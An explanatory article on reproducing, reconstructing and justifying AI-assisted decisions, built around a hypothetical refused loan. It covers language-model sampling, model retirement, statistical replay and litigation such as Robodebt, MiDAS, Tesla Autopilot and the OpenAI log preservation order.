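# Reproducibility and audit trails for AI-driven decisions

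## Reconstructing, replaying and defending a decision

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use machine learning software to make, or help make, many decisions about people. When someone disputes a decision, the organisation may have to show what happened and why it was acceptable. An audit trail helps by recording, in time order, the system's decisions and the changes and approvals behind them. Reproducibility also helps, because it means the organisation can run the system again on the same case and compare the results. The subject borrows from accounting, software engineering and the law of evidence. Language models have made it harder because they do not always give the same answer twice.

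In a hypothetical case, a self-employed courier applies to a lender on 1 October 2025 for a loan to replace a van. A statistical scoring model turns the courier's credit history into a score of 612, below the 640 at which the lender approves automatically. A search step then pulls documents from the lender's files: bank statements, a contract with a parcel company, and the lending policy's pages on irregular income. A language model, run by an outside company and reached over the internet, receives the score, the documents and a page of standing instructions (the prompt). It recommends refusal and gives a paragraph of reasons. A loan officer confirms the refusal that afternoon. The courier challenges it fourteen months later, on 1 December 2026.

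The provider is the company that supplies the language model, and the deployer is the lender that uses it. The decision record is everything the lender stored about this refusal (inputs, system version, settings, output and human review).

### How the language model produced the refusal

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, and that token joins the text before the next step begins. The setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

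pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only three tokens matter at the decisive point in the courier's file: "refuse" with a score of 2.0, "refer" with 1.6 and "approve" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 55%, 37% and 7%. At 0.5, they are 68%, 31% and 1%. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the top token. At a temperature of 1, the same file would have gone to a human underwriter more than a third of the time.

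A random seed is the starting number for the generator behind those draws. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, and the same text if the scores are also identical. The scores often differ between runs on a provider's servers, because the order of the arithmetic can change with the load on the machines. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", which identifies the combination of model and infrastructure, and told developers to expect mostly identical outputs when both matched. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, now marks the seed as deprecated and states that determinism is not guaranteed.

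### What fourteen months can remove

| Part of the system | What may have happened by December 2026 | What the lender can then no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The provider retired the version | Run the case on the model that produced the refusal |
| Scoring model | Analysts refitted it and overwrote the old one | Recompute the 612, or test which facts drove it |
| Prompt | An engineer rewrote it and kept no copy | Show which instructions the model received, or rerun it under them |
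| Retrieved documents | The lender replaced its policy and rebuilt the search index | Check the stated reasons against the pages the model received |
| Settings | Nobody stored them | Tell a chance difference in a rerun from one caused by a changed setting |
| Surrounding software | A new release changed how the system extracts "refuse" from the model's text | Show that the decision on file matches the text |
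| Staff | The loan officer left | Ask what the officer looked at before confirming |

The case in the first row is routine. If the lender had used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full identifier includes the date 29 September 2025, the challenge would have come a day after the model retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement date as 30 November 2026, after two months' notice, and requests to that version on Anthropic's own service now fail. Cloud companies that run Claude models themselves set their own retirement dates, so the version may still be available through one of them. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and hopes to restore access at some point, but that does not help a lender dealing with a complaint this week.

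If the lender had used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, it would have ten days left before the model's scheduled shutdown on 11 December 2026. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and sometimes sells dedicated capacity afterwards. It also scheduled its service for storing customers' reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026, so a lender that kept its only copy there may have lost its prompts before losing access to the model.

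A notice period gives a lender time to rerun the cases it knows it will need, but it doesn't help with refusals that nobody has contested yet.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it returns an error. A lender that recorded "temperature 0" in 2025 has an accurate record but can't use that setting in the current interface.

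*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives an example of why the software row matters. The test software extracted a decision from the model's text and filled in a default label when it could not find one. The logs did not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model had produced. If the lender's software filled in "refuse" the same way, the file would show a refusal that no model had recommended.

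### Four tasks that pass under one name

A demand that the lender "reproduce the decision" can mean several things, and they need different materials.

Reconstruction means working out from records what the system did in one case, without running it again. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading systems built on language models, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether a reviewer can recover a single decision's inputs, the context the system retrieved, its calls to other software, its output and any human intervention from the records alone. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to do this. Reconstructing the van loan decision requires the 612, the retrieved pages themselves (a list of file names would not be enough, since files change), the prompt, the model's full text and the officer's confirmation, but not a working copy of the model.

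Exact replay means running the same system on the same input and getting an identical output. It requires everything in the table except the last row to have been preserved. In some software, "replay" has a looser meaning. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that stores each model response under a hash, a short code computed from the whole request, and returns the stored response when the same request comes up again, without calling the model. This is a good way to find out what the rest of the system did with an answer, but it is reconstruction, and it doesn't show whether the model would refuse the courier again. Sending the old file to whichever model is running today isn't exact replay either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls that "a new experiment, not a reproduction" in *NovaFabric*, a report on a recording tool for AI agents.

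Where identical output is out of reach, the lender can use statistical replay, which means running the case many times and reporting how often the original decision recurs. A few runs are weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can still give the same answer several times by chance. Khatchadourian considers a system that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Similarly, a system that refuses the courier only two times in three will still produce three refusals in a row about 30% of the time.

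The lender also has to state what it held fixed in the rerun. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, where the system fetches its information again, from a controlled one, which uses frozen responses. If the lending policy changed in the spring of 2026, a live rerun mostly tests the new policy. A recurrence rate is not in itself a defence, because if it were 60%, the courier could fairly reply that the outcome was a matter of chance.

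Justifying a decision means showing that it was acceptable under the rules in force when the lender made it: the facts were right, the policy was lawful, and the lender applied it as written. Logging a decision does not justify it. According to an article in the trade publication TechTarget, a dashboard can show that an AI agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

A lender can replay a decision exactly and still be unable to defend it. Suppose the prompt included an instruction to treat applicants from certain districts as higher risk, and the law forbids that. A lender that preserved everything can reproduce the courier's refusal word for word, but the refusal is still unlawful, and the replay proves the courier's case.

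Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested a small language model on 32 real credit applications, calling it once per application at temperature zero. The model returned identical records for every application each time the test was repeated. It also approved all 32, including 12 that a conventional credit model had denied. The model was tiny by current standards and no sensible lender would use it, but the result illustrates how a system could earn a perfect repeatability score while ignoring the applicant altogether.

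A current system can also give consistent answers yet fail to reproduce a past decision. Han fitted a simple credit model twice, the second time on more data, with the code and thresholds unchanged. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 test applications (about 1.2%) got a different outcome. One applicant's score went from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold between "deny" and "refer". Each version gave its own answer ten times out of ten, so a lender that kept only the newer one would consistently reproduce the wrong outcome for the changed cases. The experiment involved no randomness or language model, and routine retraining was enough to change these outcomes. The share is small, and every changed case had started very close to a threshold, but applicants near a threshold also have the most reason to complain.

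Runs can reach the same decision through different processes. In one of Khatchadourian's synthetic cases, a record with a negative trade price, three runs all ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates a case to a human. Comparing only the final labels would show perfect agreement. If the lender's procedure requires a human to look at borderline files, a reviewer needs to find the missing call.

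Conversely, a refusal can be justified even if nobody can replay it. Suppose the policy required twelve months of trading, the courier had seven, and the lender kept the bank statements and the dated policy. Those records justify the refusal even though the model is gone.

If the courier has a right to the reason that actually drove the decision, rather than one that would have been sufficient, then justifying the decision depends on replaying it. The explanation the language model wrote in October 2025 does not establish that reason. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, notes that such explanations need not reflect the factors that drove the output, and Ren and colleagues class an agent's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". Testing that claim requires the old system. Because Han had kept the earlier credit model, it was possible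 to change one fact at a time in the denied application. Each of three changes turned "deny" into "refer", as the stated reasons predicted.

### Who asks, and what they need

The courier wants to know why the machine refused, whether the facts were right, and what would change the decision. A log of software calls is nearly useless for answering these questions, and so is a demonstration that the machine would refuse again. Han points out more generally that a record may satisfy a supervisory examiner but not a denied applicant.

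*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product, with the complaint arriving months later. Internal reviewers need to know which model version was serving that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many organisations, according to the paper, these answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads. So missing records may be less of a problem than putting the existing ones in chronological order. TechTarget adds that reviewers also need to know what the person who confirmed the decision saw, which engineers tend to overlook. If the loan officer saw only a score and a one-line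 summary, the confirmation is weak evidence that anyone weighed the parcel contract.

A regulator asks about the courier and everyone in the courier's position, so it wants records it can compare across thousands of cases. It may also want a repeatable evaluation, meaning a test of the system that is described and preserved well enough for others to rerun it and compare results. Such a test can show how the system treats irregular incomes in general, but not what happened on 1 October. Financial models and algorithms used to be easier to supervise. Ren and colleagues list three assumptions behind that older supervision: someone had written down the decision logic, the system's state was simply the firm's books, and an approved version did the same thing with the same inputs until somebody deliberately changed it. They argue that agents built on language models break all three.

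A court must first decide whether to believe the records at all, since the party that kept them is a party to the dispute. Provenance, the documented origin and history of a piece of data, a model or an output, helps the court judge this. So does tamper-evident storage, which allows others to detect later changes or deletions but does not prevent them. The records must also still exist when they are needed. A retention period fixes how long an organisation must keep a record, and a legal hold obliges it to stop deleting material that may become evidence in a dispute. If the lender's logs are deleted after twelve months and the courier complains after fourteen, a legal hold cannot recover them.

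Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as an auditor would, and their ranking also applies to the loan. The model's own paragraph of reasons is the weakest evidence. The lender's internal logs rank above it, then a rerun or stress test, then inspection of the model itself, and finally outside confirmation, such as a credit bureau's own copy of the file it sent. The ranking reflects how independent the evidence is, not how relevant, so the bureau can conclusively confirm the credit history but can't explain why the language model leaned towards refusal.

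### What different kinds of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence help show whether organisations can do any of this in practice. Court cases and public inquiries show what happened when someone actually needed the records, including failures that no designer had anticipated. But they cover only the disputes that went furthest, so they don't show how often records fail. Compliance checks across many organisations can show how often, but usually only for failures that outsiders can see.

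Design arguments like the one from Ojewale and colleagues identify the record needed to answer a question. Their bank is hypothetical, like the courier's lender, and a convincing scenario is not evidence that real banks keep such records or that a judge would find them sufficient.

Experiments measure how often an output recurs under stated conditions, and they can disprove a general claim with one counterexample. Han's refreshed credit model is a counterexample to the claim that a stable system can always account for its past decisions. It does not show how many of a particular lender's refusals would become approvals, because that depends on how many applicants are near the lender's thresholds.

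Engineering measurements cover a recording system's overhead, its speed and whether it detects an altered file. They start when an entry is captured, so a false entry sealed promptly passes every check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is careful to describe NovaFabric's exports as evidence for compliance processes, never as compliance itself.

Legal and standards texts set out which records an organisation must or should keep, and for how long. They do not establish whether organisations keep those records, or whether the records would be enough to explain one refused van loan.

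## What court cases, inquiries and compliance checks found

Some of the best-known disputes over automated decisions involved ordinary statistics or fixed formulas rather than modern AI. Public bodies in Australia, Michigan and Houston used these methods to judge people who could not check the results.

### Scores and debts that people could not check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. The software divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the quotient to place the teacher in one of five bands, the lowest of which was for values below −2. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it cited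 low scores in termination letters.

Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but not the calculation. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district had no access to it either. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher would, but still could not replicate the scores. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

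In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to throw out the teachers' claim that being unable to replicate their scores denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Smith relied on an older case in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not commission their own because their urine samples no longer existed. He thought the teachers were in much the same position. The school district objected that the constitution does not require anyone to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point", but a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 got different ratings.

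The teachers' victory was limited. Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether the score measured good teaching. The district won on the second question because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Smith also did not order SAS to disclose its code, and thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled before trial. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced that the district would restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The ruling rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds public bodies, so the courier could not use it against a private lender that refused to explain the 612.

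In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that accused people of fraud without an official reviewing their cases. It followed programmed rules rather than learning from data. As the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit recounted in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and a mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which often went to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud, and the person had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. One rule spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have received wages and benefits at the same time.

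Claimants could not point out the mistake because the questionnaire did not state what they had supposedly done or what had raised the suspicion. Agency staff later reviewed about 22,000 decisions that MiDAS had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. This is unusually good evidence because the review included people who never complained. The staff needed the case files, since rerunning MiDAS would have produced the same accusations. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

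Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000.

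Fortnightly payslips could show whether a debt was correct, but the department left recipients to produce them. Officials had previously used their legal powers to get wage records from employers. Some debts went back years, while the benefits agency had advised people to keep payslips for six months. People who had kept them only that long had no payslips to challenge the averaged income used for older debts.

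In November 2019, in Amato v Commonwealth, the government conceded before the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It had by then unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) quotes the commission on the "repeated and voluminous exchanges of personal information" between the department and the tax office, but none of that data showed the fortnightly earnings on which entitlement depended. ANAO's proposed audit, *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, would examine whether the benefits agency's automated decisions are now transparent and subject to proper quality checks.

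The courier is slightly better off than a Robodebt recipient because a bank can usually reissue old statements. But nobody outside the lender can supply the prompt or the calculation behind the 612.

### Records that companies hold

When a private company holds the records, a lawsuit can turn into a long dispute over access to them. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped a phone and bent down to get it. Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, was on. It uses neural networks to interpret camera images.

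The plaintiffs wanted the data that the car had stored about the collision, but Tesla told them it did not exist, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports that an anonymous hacker then recovered it. The data included a "snapshot" of the collision from the Autopilot control unit. According to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026), this and an annotated reconstruction of the crash helped sway the jury. Tesla's lawyers challenged the extraction. The company said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's decision to sanction Tesla in October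 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, as reported by Electrek.

In August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the result, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the appeals court in July to vacate the verdict. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

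The plaintiffs' data was in a physical unit that was removed from the car and could be handed to an expert. Few people disputing an automated decision will have that advantage. A borrower who is refused a loan, for example, has no such unit. If the lender says that a log does not exist, the borrower can only ask a court to order another search.

Patients and their families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. The program, which isn't a language model, predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents the company must hand over in the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth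 Group, Inc.*

Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce its documents on the program's design, approval and use, and the names of the people who developed it. The order also covers the work and membership of the company's internal AI Review Board and performance evaluations of the staff who recommend care. But Elkins let the company withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict.

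The plaintiffs got most of an audit trail but none of the materials for a replay, because the arguments they had left concern a contract. Federal law had barred several others. UnitedHealth promised members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. To find out whether that happened, a court needs to know who approved the program, how managers wanted staff to use it, and what happened to staff who disagreed with it. The source code would add little. The Houston teachers, by contrast, suspected a miscalculation and needed the code, which they did not have. This difference makes it hard to decide which records to keep, because the lender cannot know in 2025 which claim the courier will bring in 2026.

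The order also covers the period from January 2017, although UnitedHealth argued that it had not used nH Predict before July 2019. Elkins reasoned that the plaintiffs were entitled to compare practices before and after the insurer adopted the program. A US Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the adoption. The older records are part of the evidence in this case, though few organisations that automate a decision would think to keep records of how people used to make it.

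None of this has yet produced a finding about the patients. Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification.

The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday allege that screening by Workday's recruiting software is more likely to turn down applicants who are African American, disabled or over forty. The software includes a feature that determines how well an applicant's skills match a job. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a summary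 by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for the law firm Duane Morris.

Beeler held that the bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the tests was legal advice. Beeler also ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. A company can therefore advertise that it runs such tests and keep the results from the people who say the tool harmed them. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise employers to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. Tests that outsiders can't see are no use as repeatable evaluations, even if the advice is sound for clients.

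Accounts of the ruling differ on one detail. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, a commentary by lawyers at another firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, said that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. Both accounts could be right if the raw records are separate from the selection that Workday's lawyers made. The difference matters because the plaintiffs could use the raw records to run their own test.

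The second request failed because Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Yet some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work it out together. The courier could face the same problem if the lender said to get the logs from the language model's provider and the provider said to get them from the lender. Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, reasoning that Workday uses its own tools when hiring and that the reports are relevant to what it knew about disparities.

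### When keeping records collides with privacy

The sharpest conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy came in a copyright case rather than a challenge to a decision about a person. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI, claiming that it trained ChatGPT on their articles and that the model sometimes reproduces them. That conflict was over chat logs, which show what the model produced and which OpenAI was deleting when users asked.

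On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the purpose was to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. The concern is fair, because surviving records are a misleading sample if people delete incriminating ones more often. But the order meant storing the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case, against their express wishes.

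OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and three days later Wang (2025) refused in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. District Judge Sidney Stein kept the preservation obligation in place in June, over OpenAI's privacy objections, according to Law360. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that in October the court approved an agreement that ended the ongoing preservation but required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. The cut-off was 26 September, so the broad order had covered about four and a half months of deletions. According to MLex, the agreement also excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the continuing duty, and required OpenAI to go on preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

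The parties then fought over which logs OpenAI had to disclose. OpenAI offered to search its logs for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November that Wang instead ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised logs in full. Wang considered that removing identifying details, together with existing confidentiality orders, protected users well enough. Stein later affirmed the order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

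Anonymised logs suit the newspapers because they want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces an article across many conversations. The courier is asking about one file, and nobody can answer that from a record stripped of the name, account and parcel contract. Anonymising would therefore solve the privacy problem for a regulator studying thousands of refusals, but it would destroy the evidence needed to examine any single refusal.

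Once a courier who was refused a loan has complained, a legal hold on that courier's file is narrow and hardly controversial. But the lender doesn't know in advance which applicants will complain. It can keep every applicant's bank statements for years, which exposes them all to a leak or a court order, or it can delete the statements and lose those needed for later complaints. A refused courier might well ask the lender to erase the statements in November 2025 and then need them a year later.

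Transport for NSW, the transport department of New South Wales, deals with this by sorting early the images its AI checks for drivers without seatbelts. It promptly deletes images that show no offence, and crops and pixelates the ones it escalates, according to *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a report in the Australian trade publication IDM. At least three people review each potential offence before anyone is fined. This keeps the evidence for people who might contest a fine, but nobody can check the deleted images to see which offences the software missed, or whether it missed them more often for some drivers than for others. A lender that kept only its refusals would have a similar gap, because the courier may want to know how it treated other self-employed applicants whom it approved.

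### How often records are missing

Court cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because the people who sue tend to be those harmed most, and settlements leave many questions without a ruling. The cases do give an idea of how long records have to last, which can be much longer than the fourteen months a complaint might take to arrive. The jury reached its verdict against Tesla more than six years after the crash. The order against UnitedHealth came over two years into the lawsuit and covers documents that were by then nine years old.

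Compliance rates have been studied most closely for New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The posted summary contains nothing about individual applicants.

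Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 posted audits (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers may not reflect widespread violations, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets that test. The paper is named after the resulting problem, which is that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

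Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered the existing reports in *Auditing the Audits*. They found 44, covering 116 bias audits, and reported that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit. That figure has the same ambiguity.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, had better access. A December 2025 audit examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances. One company can have several, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still,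 two official teams reviewed the same public documents and reached very different counts, which should lower confidence in any compliance rate based on a single review.

The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints, but when auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that applicants were content. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Its inspectors would then examine more than the published page for the first time, though a demonstration in 2026 won't show why a tool rejected someone in 2024.

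### Governments' lists of their own AI

Several auditors have recently asked the more basic question of whether public bodies know what AI they are running. Although a list of systems doesn't record their decisions, an agency that doesn't know it has a system won't log that system's decisions or think to preserve its files when a dispute begins.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the tax authority's list. The Audit Office of New South Wales looked at ten state agencies in *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). Australia's federal information commissioner reviewed what 23 agencies disclose. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* and RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers, both covered the review. In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial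 Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers, among other things, the vendors that the province approved to supply doctors with AI note-taking software.

| Checked by | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | The Internal Revenue Service's internal inventory of June 2025, with 126 active uses of AI | 62 entries with at least one quality problem, and some tools missing altogether |
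| Audit Office of NSW | AI registers at 10 agencies, and 15 AI projects | All 10 had a register, but IDM reports that only 4 recorded the AI they had formally assessed. Of the 15 projects, 4 had no cyber risk assessment |
| Australia's information commissioner | Websites and public statements of 23 federal agencies, October 2025 | 4 disclosed automated decision-making, 2 probably used it without disclosing it, and for 17 it was impossible to tell |
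| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 approved vendors of AI note-taking software | 11 had submitted no outside audit report or security certification |

The Australian federal figures have the same weakness as the early counts in New York, because the reviewers worked only from what agencies had published. For 17 of 23 agencies, the reviewers could not tell whether the agency made no automated decisions or made them without disclosing it.

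GAO's auditors saw the internal inventory and interviewed the people responsible, so they could explain why entries were wrong. A tool for finding possible insider threats had been in development since November 2022 but was not added to the inventory until June 2025. Officials did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had left out several tools that help it build cases, partly because staff thought the rules didn't cover contractors' software. In early 2025 the agency suspended its quality reviews of the inventory after losing staff, and it accepted partial entries, reasoning that a name and a contact were better than nothing. Even GAO could not count everything that was missing, because nobody had searched thousands of the agency's contract documents for AI.

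GAO found that the tax agency had listed three uses of one tool under a single entry. The agency had built the tool to choose returns for research audits, and two other units then adopted it to choose returns for ordinary enforcement audits. The agency saw no problem because the goals were similar, but GAO thought separate entries would show when each use began and what risks it carried. A taxpayer who wanted to contest a decision and know why the agency had picked a particular return would have to start from an entry that combined research and enforcement.

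Other checks found simpler failures. Federal agencies have had to disclose their uses of AI since 2020, but the US Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). New York City still has no complete list of its agencies' AI tools and relies on the agencies to report their own, according to a follow-up audit by the State Comptroller, covered in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The city must also set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but by August the city had budgeted six posts for it and announced nothing more.

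In Ontario, some suppliers' paperwork was incomplete. Besides the 11 vendors with no outside audit or certification, 5 had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required, and the province approved them anyway. A lender that rents its language model from another company can't inspect the model, so it depends on documents like these. Ontario's evaluators did try the products, and they noted errors in the medical notes from most of the approved vendors' systems.

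## Arguments about what a decision record must contain

Ontario had listed the documents it wanted from suppliers, so its auditors could count the missing ones, but there is no agreed list of what the record of a single automated decision must contain. Researchers have proposed several since 2017, and their lists differ because they worry about different failures. These include an official who bends the rule for one person, a bad choice that an organisation made long before anyone applied, and a system change that nobody can date.

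### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing the source code would not show whether the lender applied its rule or somebody singled the courier out. Most people cannot read code, and even experts often fail to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code contains only the method of learning, while the rule that produced the 612 comes from the data. Even a reader who understood every line would not know whether the lender ran that code on 1 October. A lender that refits its model every few months might also disclose a rule it no longer uses.

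Kroll and colleagues want the lender to prove "procedural regularity", which has four parts. The lender must use the same policy for every case, and must have fixed and recorded that policy before it knew who would apply. Anyone who has the policy and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If the process uses random numbers, no interested party may control them. The proof relies on two cryptographic tools.

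A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope:

1. The lender puts a file, such as the prompt, through a calculation that produces a short string of characters and an opening key.
2. It publishes the string somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work out the prompt from the string.
3. If the courier sues, the lender gives the court the prompt and the key, and the court checks them against the string. Finding a different prompt and key that also match is practically impossible, so the lender can't swap a discriminatory prompt for a neutral one after the complaint.

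The lender could still refuse to open the envelope or claim to have lost the key. The court might then assume the worst, but it would not know what the lender was hiding, or whether the envelope had ever held a real policy.

A zero-knowledge proof reduces that risk by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In a standard example, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The holder hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks which happened. A friend who was bluffing would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the holder is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

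The lender would publish separate commitments to its policy, the courier's file and the refusal. It would then publish a proof that applying the committed policy to the committed file gives the committed refusal. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the credit formula or the bank statements. If the policy commitment is the same for every applicant, the lender applied the same policy to all of them. The lender could also prove narrower facts, such as that the score would have been the same if the file had recorded a different gender.

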